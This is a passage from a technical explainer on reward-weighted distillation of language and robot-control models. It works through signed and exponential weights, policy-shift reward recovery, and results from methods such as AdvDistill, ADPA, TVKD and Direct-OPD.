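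This includes prompts on which all eight replies are correct. Their rewards differ only because of length and format, but dividing by σ magnifies the differences, so the student learns mainly which correct reply is shorter. Such prompts are probably common in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the teacher scores 89%.

AdvDistill adds a separate penalty for wrong answers:

0.5 × [−log(1 − p)]

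Here p is the average probability that the student gives to the tokens of a wrong reply. The penalty falls to zero as p does, so making an already unlikely reply even less likely barely reduces it. The softmax part of the loss still gives a wrong reply a small positive weight, while the penalty part pushes the reply's probability down.

Padarha trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with one of the same size that learned only from the teacher's best reply to each prompt, a strict form of filtering. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

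| Test | Student before training | Best reply only | AdvDistill | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.5 | 72.9 | 91.5 | 88.6 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 30.1 | 51.1 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| OPEN-S1 (harder maths) | 13.5 | 14.7 | 22.8 | 26.0 |
| OPEN-RS (harder maths, not in training) | 15.2 | 13.8 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 15.9 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 37.5 |

The student outscored its teacher on the two easier maths tests but did worse than the filtered student on MMLU-Pro. Padarha suggests that general knowledge depends on memorising many separate facts, which a generic reward does little to help. Training took 43.5 GPU hours instead of 9.5. On the easier maths tests, the student's wrong answers were nearly twice as long as its right ones, and outside those tests it followed the requested format much less reliably. The two students differ in the number of replies,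 the weights and the penalty, so the gains in maths could come from any of the three.

### Signed weights

Signed weights build the penalty into the weight. Averaged over the teacher's 1,000 replies, the quantity to maximise is each reply's frequency times its advantage times its log-probability:

F = 0.04 log π(A) − 0.09 log π(B) + 0.10 log π(C) − 0.05 log π(D)

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each option and makes the probabilities proportional to exp(logit). The derivative of F with respect to one reply's logit is

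μ(a) A(a) − π(a) Σ μ(b) A(b)

where μ is the teacher's policy. The sum is zero, since these are the teacher's own advantages. The first training step therefore changes the logits in proportion to 0.04, −0.09, 0.10 and −0.05. B falls more than D, even though D is worse, because the teacher gives B three times as often. A step of size 1 raises the student's average reward from 0.500 to 0.522.

If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, these four numbers are also the derivatives of the average reward, so signed weights initially move the student in the direction that increases reward fastest. Exponential weights with a large β initially move it in the same direction, since exp(A/β) is then close to 1 + A/β. The 1 is a plain imitation term that keeps the student near the teacher, and signed weights omit it.

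### No maximum on fixed data

Without that term, F has no maximum, because each tenfold reduction in π(B) adds 0.09 × log 10, or about 0.21, however small π(B) already is. Once B is down to one reply in a thousand, reducing it further hardly changes the student's average reward, but training still pushes π(B) down just as strongly. In a real network, which uses the same parameters for every prompt, this can also damage unrelated behaviour.

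In the four-reply example, the record and its advantages are fixed, so the sum in the derivative stays at zero and each logit's change is the same at every step. After t steps of size 1, the student's probabilities are proportional to μ(a) exp(t μ(a) A(a)). Eventually the student always gives the reply with the largest product of frequency and advantage. Here that reply is C, which also happens to be the best one.

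Suppose the teacher had instead given A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average reward would still be 0.5 and the advantages would not change, but the steps would be 0.06, −0.06, 0.05 and −0.05. The student's average reward would rise to about 0.64 and then fall towards 0.6, as A displaced the better but rarer C. Exponential weights with a low β would still favour C.

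When a prompt has only one recorded reply, positive weights can only make the student copy it, as Kozakowski and colleagues proved. A negative weight makes the reply less likely, but the freed probability goes to all other replies in proportion to the probabilities the student already assigns them. Some of those replies may be text that the teacher would never write.

### Four remedies

If the student writes new replies after every step, a poor reply contributes π(a)A(a), which shrinks towards zero as the student gives that reply less often. Training then maximises the average reward, which cannot exceed 1 in the example. This requires generating and scoring new replies throughout training.

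With an old record, a developer can imitate this effect by multiplying each weight by π(a)/μ(a), the student's probability of reply a divided by the teacher's. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, a 2025 method, applies this ratio only to poor replies and caps it at 1, while good replies keep their full weight. Once the student gives B with probability 0.03 instead of the teacher's 0.3, B's weight shrinks from −0.3 to −0.03. This requires knowing or estimating the teacher's probabilities.

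Adding c times the plain imitation loss anchors the student to the teacher and changes every weight from A to A + c. The objective then has a maximum only if c is at least the magnitude of the most negative advantage, which is 0.5 in the example. With this c, the weights become the original rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 1 and 0, so the anchored method is reward-weighted regression and the student earns 0.712.

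This anchor works because plain imitation penalises the forward KL, which grows without limit as the student drops one of the teacher's replies. The reverse KL stays finite, so on a fixed dataset a reverse-KL penalty of any weight cannot offset the unlimited gain from eliminating B. With fresh samples, such a penalty is enough because the reward is bounded.

PPO's clipping removes a poor reply from the gradient once the student's probability for it has fallen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the reply was sampled. B's probability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.24, and B would then have no effect on the gradient until new replies were sampled. Capping the size of the weights is not enough, because even a weight of −0.01 leaves the objective without a maximum.

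**Smaller weights on poor replies.** A developer can subtract a baseline below the average reward. Asymmetric REINFORCE, also from 2025, makes this baseline adjustable. A baseline of 0.3 gives weights of 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.3. F still has no maximum, but the weights now average 0.2 instead of zero. This adds −0.2π(a) to each logit's step, which holds back any reply that becomes very common. B and D still disappear, but the student settles at 0.45 for A and 0.55 for C, for an average reward of 0.82. With the altered teacher, the student keeps C at about 22% instead of losing it. If the baseline is above the average, the extra term instead pushes up replies that are already common.

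### Sign and size

On-policy distillation already uses signed weights on fresh samples, weighting each token by the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In *TV-Regulated OPD*, Xiao, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of this signal comes from the weights' signs and how much from their sizes. Their teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was the same model before that training. In three variants, they kept the original signs but set every size to 1, gave all the tokens in a reply the same average size, or shuffled the sizes among a reply's tokens.

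| Weights | Average over training, AIME 2024 and 2025 | Best score, AIME 2024 | Best score, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.40 | 47.50 | 35.83 |
| Sign only | 36.29 | 50.00 | 37.50 |
| Same size throughout a reply | 34.67 | 47.50 | 36.25 |
| Shuffled sizes | 34.35 | 46.67 | 35.00 |

The differences are small and come from few runs, and Xiao and colleagues do not treat them as statistically significant. Still, even random sizes lowered the student's score by only about a point. One reason may be that the original sizes are very uneven. In a batch of about 492,000 tokens, the median size was 0.106 and the largest was 34.58, and the top 1% of tokens accounted for 41% of the sum of squares. A few tokens on which the teacher and student disagree sharply can therefore dominate an update.

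The sign is also enough mathematically when the samples are fresh. Sign-only weights then reduce the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Like the reverse KL, this distance is zero only when the student matches the teacher, so changing the sizes of the weights affects the course of training but not its target. This argument does not extend to reward advantages on a fixed record, where signs alone would treat A and C as equally good.

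None of these variants removed the sign, but the running example indicates what would happen if one did. When the student gives all four replies equally often, their weights are 0.47, 0.18, −0.22 and −0.92. Without the minus signs, D would have the largest weight, so training would raise D's probability fastest, even though the teacher gives D least often.

Sign-only weights have the drawback that updates do not shrink as the student approaches the teacher. Xiao and colleagues therefore multiply the signs by a shared factor that shrinks with the estimated total variation distance. On six maths benchmarks, this raised the average score from 53.96% to 54.63% for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and from 67.01% to 68.51% for an 8-billion-parameter pair. The benefit was clearer late in training. Between steps 500 and 625, the smaller student averaged 43.06% on the two AIME sets, compared with 40.87%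 for standard on-policy distillation.

### Which replies a teacher should reweight

A reward at the end of a reply gives every token in the reply the same advantage. A teacher can refine this by indicating which tokens deserve more of the credit, but the teacher's guidance may be less useful for failed replies than for successful ones.

*Hint-Informed Self-Distillation for Reasoning Segmentation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the object in an image that a question refers to, such as the hardest part of an animal's body. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a written hint, which names the target, lists its visible features and explains how to tell it apart from similar objects. For each token of the student's reply, the method computes the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's and limits it to between 0.9 and 1.1.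 If the reply's advantage is positive, this ratio adjusts the token's weight. If the advantage is negative, all tokens keep the original negative weight.

The reason is that the hint describes a route to the correct object but not why a particular reply failed. A token in a failed reply may be improbable given the hint but harmless, with the actual mistake elsewhere. Punishing that token more heavily would treat a departure from the hint as a mistake.

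Jiang and colleagues tested this by reweighting failed replies too. On the ReasonSeg benchmark, they measured the average overlap between the region the model selects and the correct one.

| Teacher's adjustment | Test set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 60.45 |
| Successful and failed replies | 57.88 | 62.35 |
| Successful replies only | 60.45 | 63.76 |

On the test set, extending the adjustment to failed replies removed almost all of the gain. The result needs replication because a three-point effect is surprisingly large for an adjustment that changes a token's weight by at most 5% and fades to zero over the first quarter of training. The comparison also gives only one figure per variant, with no measure of variation between runs.

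In this method the reward still pushes failed replies down. *ROAD-VLA* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested training without this push. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. It takes in camera images and written instructions and outputs movements as sequences of tokens. ROAD-VLA builds the teacher from the student by standardising each sampled action's advantage, limiting the result to between −2 and 2, and adding it to the logits of the action's tokens. The student then imitates the modified distribution using forward KL.

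The same construction, applied to the four replies, shows why negative weights are safe here. B's advantage divided by the standard deviation of 0.33 is −0.92. If a student that matches the original teacher samples B, the new target lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.15. If it samples C, the target raises C's probability from 0.20 to 0.54. Every reply keeps some probability in the target, so imitating it has a definite end point, and the pressure to lower a poor reply's probability weakens as that reply becomes rare.

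In a task with several distracting objects, Wang and colleagues compared signed weights with a version that set negative weights to zero. The figures are success rates over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Method | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78% ± 6 | 61% ± 6 |
| Positive weights only | 67% ± 8 | 57% ± 7 |
| Signed weights | 80% ± 6 | 63% ± 4 |

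Signed weights did better than positive-only weights in these figures, clearly so in familiar conditions, although the main text describes the two versions as equally good. The positive-only version did worse than PPO. Wang and colleagues point out that many action sequences in such tasks are suboptimal, so negative weights carry useful information about what to avoid. Across all seven environments, the signed method averaged 88% in familiar conditions and 73% in unfamiliar ones, against 85% and 69% for PPO, but took 1.6 times as long to train.

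The two studies are compatible. Both keep the negative signal from the reward and apply it to fresh samples. Jiang and colleagues remove a different signal, the teacher's estimate of which tokens caused a reply to fail.

### Following the value function's gradient

All of these weights use the value function only to judge actions already taken. If actions are continuous, a developer can also use the gradient of Q to find which change to an action would increase Q. Suppose a record contains torques of 1 and 2, and Q is higher for 2. Weighted imitation that produces a single average torque gives a value between 1 and 2, whereas following the gradient can lead to 2.3, which is an improvement only if Q is still accurate there.

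In 2024, this was the stronger approach in a broad comparison. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, first trained value functions on fixed datasets and then used the same value functions to train policies in different ways. One was advantage-weighted regression. Another maximised

Q(s, m(s)) + α log π(a|s)

where m(s) is the policy's average action in state s and the second term, which is plain imitation, keeps the policy near the recorded actions. They varied the amount of data for both stages and averaged the results over eight training runs.

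The gradient method did about as well as advantage weighting or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. On a simulated cheetah, it scored 131 to advantage weighting's 78 with one value function, and 101 to 71 with another. The two methods scored about the same on a hopping robot. How a policy used the value function often mattered more than how the value function was trained. Park and colleagues concluded that weighted imitation does not fully use what the value function has learned.

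This conclusion applies less directly to language models. There is no reply halfway between A and C, and a token cannot change by a small amount, as a torque can from 2 to 2.3. A language model can instead generate several candidates and compare their values. Park and colleagues also tested this approach on robots. It did better than advantage weighting on most of the maze and cheetah tasks, but worse on the hopping robot with one of the value functions.

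### Conditioning the policy on the advantage

Another alternative trains on every recorded action with equal weight but gives the policy the action's advantage as an extra input. After training, the user sets this input to a high value. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this approach in 2025 for its model π*0.6. Its method, RECAP, reduces the advantage to a two-valued label. If the label records whether the advantage is positive, a perfectly trained policy given the label "good" produces replies A and C with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, as filtering does. Unlike a filtered policy, it also learns from the poor examples, which may help it learn the task in general.

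Using the exact advantage as the input causes new problems, which *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) analyses. A policy with this input is trained to match the requested advantage, so a request for 0.1 produces A and rules out the better reply C. A request for 0.8 is outside the record, so the result is unpredictable.

In practice, the requested advantage may barely affect the policy's actions. When Zhou and Levine replaced the true advantages with random ones, the training gradient hardly changed. Changing the requested advantage altered the policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise used to generate them. A likely cause is that the datasets contain only one action for most states, which also makes positive weights fail. For those states, the policy is never trained on both a better and a worse action, so it can't learn how they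 differ.

For each recorded state, Advantage Guidance samples seven additional actions from a policy trained by plain imitation. A value function estimates the advantages of all eight actions, including the recorded one. A policy conditioned on advantage then learns only a correction to the imitation policy, which makes it harder for training to neglect the advantage input.

The final component removes the need to choose a single target. Each training label y is the advantage plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, the policy's log-probability for an action, given y, contains the term −(y − A)²/(2s²). Subtracting the log-probability for a low label y₋ from the one for a high label y₊ cancels the A² terms and leaves

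A (y₊ − y₋)/s² + a constant

Multiplying this difference by a guidance strength w and adding it to the imitation policy's log-probability gives μ(a|s) exp(A/β), up to normalisation, with

1/β = w (y₊ − y₋)/s²

Exponential weights give the same target. For the four replies, labels of 1 and −1 with s = 1 and w = 1 correspond to β = 0.5 and give C a probability of 0.44. A developer can change β after training by changing w, without retraining the policy. The identity is exact for finished actions. The policies in the experiments produce an action by gradually removing noise, and the formula is an approximation when applied at each intermediate stage.

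Zhou and Levine compared the methods on simulated manipulation tasks, using the same value function for every method. The first four rows give results for recordings of scripted behaviour aimed at random goals, and the last three give results for mostly successful demonstrations. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Tasks | Filtered | Exponential weights | Conditioned on advantage | Value gradient | Advantage Guidance |
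|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 75.7 | 87.9 | 91.8 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Scene | 89.9 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| One block | 75.1 | 61.6 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks | 55.4 | 35.4 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Chamber | 48.7 | 39.5 | 46.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

Filtering beat exponential weights by 9 to 20 percentage points on the demonstration data, although it did worse in the four-reply calculation. That calculation assumes exact advantages and a student that can match the target perfectly, and neither condition holds here. On the puzzles, all three methods that learn only from recorded actions succeeded less than 3% of the time. The value-gradient method and Advantage Guidance, which also use the value function to evaluate unrecorded actions, reached 64% and 79%.

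Adding the extra actions improved results on both kinds of data, but the benefit levelled off at around seven per state. Contrasting high and low labels made little difference on the scripted data, where asking for a suitably high advantage worked about as well. The contrast helped considerably on the demonstrations, because high requests fell outside the range of the training data.

A simpler way to use the same value function is to sample several actions from the imitation policy and take the one with the highest Q. With enough samples, this slightly outperformed Advantage Guidance on the scripted data, but it still did worse on the demonstrations and needed much more computation per action.

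## Reading preferences from what reinforcement learning changed in the teacher

Every weight so far depends on a measured reward or a learned value. A developer who downloads an open model may have neither, since a laboratory can publish a model without its reward function. If the laboratory also released the model from before reinforcement learning, the developer can estimate the reward by comparing the two models. Replies that training made more likely probably received higher rewards than replies it made less likely.

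### Recovering a reward from two versions of a model

Suppose a laboratory starts from a policy π_before and maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from that starting policy. As in the derivation of advantage-weighted regression, the best policy reweights the starting one exponentially:

π_after(y|x) = π_before(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a whole reply. Weighted imitation uses this formula to get from rewards to a policy. Taking logarithms allows the calculation to run backwards:

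log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

The left-hand side is the policy shift. It equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

We can see what this recovers in the running example by treating the original four-reply policy as the model before training and the exponential target with β = 0.5 as the model after training.

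| Reply | Before | After | Policy shift | 0.5 × shift + 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.396 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.133 | −0.81 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.030 | −1.21 | −0.5 |

The last column matches the original advantages exactly, but computing it requires knowing β. The shifts alone show only that C beats A by 0.8 units, which could mean a reward difference of 0.4 if β = 0.5, or 4 if β = 5. Feng and colleagues point out that the two models do not contain enough information to separate the size of the reward from β.

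Because of the constant, reply A has a slightly negative shift even though it earns more than average. A shift of zero corresponds to a reward of 0.605 here, while the average reward is 0.5, because exponential averaging gives extra weight to the best replies. Like any baseline, the constant cancels with normalised exponential weights but not with signed weights on a fixed record, where training would lower A's probability.

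### Real teachers fit the identity only roughly

The identity assumes the teacher reached the best policy for its KL-penalised objective. Feng and colleagues trained some of their teachers with a KL coefficient of zero, as did *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring replies, and the shift for every other reply is minus infinity. Real training stops long before that point. Hou and colleagues use the identity to motivate their method and state that they do not assume the teacher reached the optimum.

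The shift from a short training run depends on how often the model tried a reply as well as how good the reply is, so it doesn't measure reward exactly. In the running example, the first step with signed weights lowered B more than D, although D earns less, because the model gave B more often.

The shift of a whole reply is the sum of the shifts of its tokens, because a language model's log-probability for a reply is a sum over tokens. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, show what each token's share means for a teacher at its optimum:

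β [log π_after(a|s) − log π_before(a|s)] = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Q* and V* are the best achievable values when the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. A token's shift is therefore an advantage that already accounts for rewards later in the reply. A developer can compute it for every token in the vocabulary without generating any continuations.

### Two log-ratios for one token

Ordinary on-policy distillation uses a different log-ratio, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. This ratio takes the place of the advantage in a policy-gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning that samples actions from a policy and changes their log-probabilities in proportion to their advantages. At any one state, the direction that reduces the reverse KL fastest is

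Σ π_θ(a) [log π_teacher(a) − log π_θ(a)] ∇ log π_θ(a)

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the student's parameters. Differentiating the student's own log-probability inside the KL produces one more term, but it averages to zero because probabilities always add up to one. Some developers therefore feed the log-ratio straight into existing reinforcement-learning software. Yu and colleagues, like DeepSeek, compare many candidate tokens at each position instead.

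A single choice between three tokens illustrates the difference between the two ratios.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Teacher after training | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Student | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Log-ratio, teacher to student | 1.39 | −0.88 | 0.15 |
| Policy shift | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.15 |

Ordinary distillation ends when the student's probabilities reach 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, where the log-ratios are all zero. The policy shift depends only on the teacher, so training the student doesn't change it.

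If training only maximises the average shift, the objective is 0.69π(1) − 0.69π(2) + 0.15π(3). This is linear in the student's probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on token 1, which has the largest coefficient. The student would then never choose token 3, which the teacher also came to favour.

A KL penalty towards the student's own starting policy π_S prevents this. With coefficient α, the best policy becomes

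π(a) ∝ π_S(a) [π_after(a)/π_before(a)]^(1/α)

With α = 1, the three products are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.3 × 1.17 = 0.35. Dividing each by their sum, 0.85, gives the target.

| KL coefficient α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.159 | 0.477 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.353 | 0.412 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.157 | 0.426 |
| 0.1 | 0.986 | <0.001 | 0.014 |

At α = 1, the student ends up choosing token 3 most often, while the teacher prefers token 1. Reinforcement learning made both tokens more likely in the teacher, but the student started out three times as likely to choose token 3 as token 1. The student learns only the change in the teacher's preferences, so its own initial preferences still affect which token it chooses most often.

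### ADPA

Gao and colleagues used the policy shift to pass human preferences from a large model to a small one. Their teachers learned those preferences through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other. DPO uses β times the policy shift as the reward and fits it to these preferences. The identity therefore applies better to a DPO-trained teacher than to one trained without a KL penalty.

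Their method, ADPA, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on 10,000 instructions with good responses. The teacher at this stage serves as the reference.
2. Train a copy of the teacher with DPO.
3. Let the student write a reply to each prompt in the preference data.
4. At each position in these replies, store the difference between the two teachers' log-probabilities for the 50 most probable tokens.
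5. Train the student on the stored differences and the preferred replies.

The loss is

L = −(average log π_θ over the tokens of the preferred reply) − λ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a|s_t) [log π_DPO(a|s_t) − log π_ref(a|s_t)]

The first part is plain imitation of the reply that people preferred. The second rewards the student, at every position t of the reply it wrote earlier, for giving probability to tokens that DPO made more likely. Step 4 leaves out any token that DPO pushed out of the teacher's top 50, which probably weakens the signal because some of the most strongly discouraged tokens carry no penalty.

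The main experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion as the student, on two preference datasets. MT-Bench scores are GPT-4's ratings of replies, out of 10. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of the ADPA student, so the ADPA student's own win rate is 50% by definition.

| Method | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | Win rate | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Win rate |
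|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 3.29 | 25.1% | 3.29 | 36.8% |
| DPO on the student | 3.40 | 33.2% | 3.38 | 39.3% |
| WPO, a variant of DPO | 3.68 | 39.4% | 3.51 | 48.7% |
| Matching the DPO teacher (DCKD) | 3.50 | 37.5% | 3.44 | 40.5% |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 50.0% | 3.62 | 50.0% |
| ADPA starting from DCKD | 4.02 | 53.8% | 3.99 | 60.9% |
| DPO teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% | 6.38 | 90.3% |

DCKD trains the student to imitate the DPO teacher's token probabilities on both preferred and rejected replies. Applying DCKD first and then ADPA produced the best student on both datasets. ADPA alone was clearly ahead on the first dataset but barely ahead of WPO on the second. All the students performed far worse than the teacher.

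To test whether comparing two teachers mattered, Gao and colleagues removed the reference and rewarded other students for tokens to which the DPO teacher gave high probability. The win rate against full ADPA was 31.6% for the student with 500 million parameters, 36.6% for the one with 1.8 billion and 46.2% for the one with 7 billion. Removing the reference hurt the largest student least, and its teacher, with 13 billion parameters, was less than twice its size. This fits the idea that subtracting the reference removes tendencies of the teacher that a much smaller model cannot use.

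The source of the text mattered just as much. With the 1.8-billion-parameter student, ADPA won only 30.5% of comparisons when the stored replies came from the teacher and 30.6% when they were the dataset's preferred replies. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between those replies and what the student writes when in use. The student did not write the dataset's rejected replies either, yet ADPA won 49.1% with them, perhaps because their weaknesses resemble the student's own.

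They also compared two ways of turning the shift into a fixed target. Always imitating the token with the largest shift had a 41.8% win rate against ADPA, and applying a softmax to β times the shift had 28.2%. The second result is unsurprising because β was only 0.05. At that value, a token whose probability doubled gets only about 3.5% more weight than one whose probability did not change, so the target is close to uniform over the stored tokens.

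For the 1.8-billion-parameter student, scores from a separate reward model rose as the weight λ increased to 3, then fell at higher values. The linear form of the advantage term probably explains the decline. Plain imitation constrains the student only on the text of the preferred replies, whereas the advantage term acts on the student's own text. Nothing in the loss keeps the student's probabilities spread out on its own text, and the only restraint there comes from using the same network for both kinds of text.

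### Using the teacher's value to weight preference pairs

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, keep human preferences as the main signal and use a DPO-trained teacher only to adjust it. Their method, TVKD, treats the teacher's logits as action values Q(s,a) and computes the value of a state as

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

Each token then receives a bonus equal to V after the token minus V before it. Summed over a whole reply, the bonuses equal V at the end minus V at the start, because the values in between cancel. TVKD adds these bonuses to the DPO loss. The student still learns to raise the probability of the preferred reply and lower that of the rejected one, and the teacher only changes how strongly each pair counts. A pair counts more if the teacher's V is higher at the end of the preferred reply.

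Kwon and colleagues chose this form because a 1999 theorem shows that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. But the theorem applies only when every reply ends at the same value. In that case, the two replies in a pair get equal bonuses, because they start from the same prompt, and the bonuses cancel from the loss. Any effect of TVKD must therefore come from differences between end values, which the theorem does not cover.

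They repeated the comparison with ADPA using the same pair of Llama models. GPT-4o mini graded the replies this time, so the scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

| Method | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the student | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| DPO teacher | 5.74 | 5.63 |

TVKD also won 52% and 55% of direct comparisons with ADPA, and it needs no text from the student. Using the teacher's log-probability as the bonus lowered the MT-Bench score on the first dataset to 3.43. These results also weaken the case for ADPA, which barely beats plain DPO on the first dataset and does worse than DPO on the second.

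It is less clear why TVKD works. Kwon and colleagues report that the bonus alone was higher for the reply people preferred only 25.8% of the time. This is above the 19.6% for plain log-probabilities but well below the 50% that guessing would give. They did not test weak or mismatched teachers.

### Direct-OPD

Feng and colleagues applied the policy shift to reinforcement learning on maths problems, including cases where the student is already better than the teacher. Their method, Direct-OPD, maximises

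the average of log π_after(y|x) − log π_before(y|x) over the student's own replies, minus α KL(π_θ‖π_S)

If the identity holds, the best policy is π_S exp(r/(αβ)), up to normalisation. This is the policy that reinforcement learning would produce if it started from the student and used the teacher's reward.

The method works token by token. The student writes a reply of at most 2,048 tokens. At each position, both versions of the teacher score the 16 tokens that the student finds most probable, and each token's weight is its shift times the student's probability for it. Strictly, the weight should also include the shifts of the later tokens it leads to, but Direct-OPD leaves these out to make the updates simpler and less noisy.

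The first teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning had raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 51.3%. A second teacher of the same size came from another training pipeline and improved from 61.8% to 72.5%.

| Teacher | Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| First | Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
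| First | R1-Distill, 7 billion | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Second | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| Second | R1-Distill, 7 billion | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter student started 21 points above its teacher on AIME 2024 and still gained 5 points. The 7-billion-parameter student gained 6 points, even though ordinary distillation from the same teacher lowered its score. The smallest student gained about as much from the first teacher as from the much stronger second one.

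Each transfer took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, not counting the teacher's training. Even with that training included, transfer can take less compute than reinforcement learning on the large model. Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher for 1,500 steps in about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, while the same number of steps on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 320 hours. The small model's shift produced a better 7-billion-parameter student than direct training did for the same number of steps. The shift after 300 steps was weaker than those from later checkpoints.

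### Where the shift is reliable

A log-ratio can be large for tokens that the teacher almost never writes. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, its shift is 2.3, more than three times that of token 1 in the example. This shift may reflect only chance changes in the network. Feng and colleagues found that two settings determine how often the student reaches text where such shifts occur.

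With a fixed KL coefficient of 1, 40 steps of training on replies of up to 6,000 tokens moved the 1.7-billion-parameter student further in the teacher's direction than 40 steps on replies of up to 2,000. However, the student averaged 45.6% on the two AIME sets with the longer replies and 48.8% with the shorter ones. The researchers suggest that late in a long reply, the text is too unlike the small teacher's own for the teacher's shift to mean much. Training on short replies was enough to change the student's behaviour throughout test replies of about 16,000 tokens.

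The other setting is the KL coefficient. If it is too low, the student drifts into text that is improbable under both versions of the teacher, and if it is too high, the student barely changes. The best value differed between teacher–student pairs, as expected when the scale of the shift is unknown. The average shift during training was not a reliable guide to choosing the coefficient, because a higher shift sometimes accompanied worse test results.

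Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. They raise it by 1% after each batch in which the student's average shift is positive and lower it by 1% if the average is negative, within a range of 0.5 to 2.5. A short calculation shows what this rule aims for. Over all tokens, the average shift under the student's policy equals

KL(student‖teacher before) − KL(student‖teacher after)

An average of zero means that the student is equally far from both versions of the teacher. In the three-token example, the average starts at −0.30, so α falls. If the student reaches its target for each α, the average reaches zero when α is about 0.94. The average also moved towards zero in the experiments, after an initial correction.

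Earlier work linked the success of ordinary on-policy distillation to the teacher and student increasingly agreeing on which tokens are most probable. With Direct-OPD, students from a different model family improved even though this agreement stayed low. The models must still divide text into the same tokens, because the method compares probabilities for each token.

### Turning the shift into a teacher

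Yu and colleagues use the same change differently. They add the difference between two small models' logits to those of the student's starting model:

proxy teacher ∝ π_S(a) [π₊(a)/π₋(a)]^κ

Here π₊ is the better small model, π₋ is the worse one, and κ sets the strength. If π₊ and π₋ are a teacher after and before reinforcement learning, the formula gives the same token-level target as a KL coefficient of 1/κ. With κ = 1, the three-token example again gives 0.235, 0.353 and 0.412. The student learns from this proxy by ordinary on-policy distillation, so the updates shrink to zero as the student approaches the target.

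The formula works with any pair of models, so Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of difference. The student was Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The figures are average percentages over four maths and three coding benchmarks.

| Source of the difference | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4-billion model after RL minus before RL | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4-billion model minus 0.6-billion model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
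| 4-billion model with a correct hint minus a wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary distillation from the RL-trained model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| RL-trained 4-billion model itself | 48.8 | 61.5 |

All three differences helped, including the two that involved no reinforcement learning. In maths, the change made by reinforcement learning added 35 points, while the difference in size added 6 and the hints added 1.4. The method also did less damage than ordinary distillation outside the training domain. After training on maths, the student's score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 26.3% to 27.0%, whereas ordinary distillation lowered it to 25.9%. Each training step took 20% longer, and setting κ too high reduced scores on most benchmarks.

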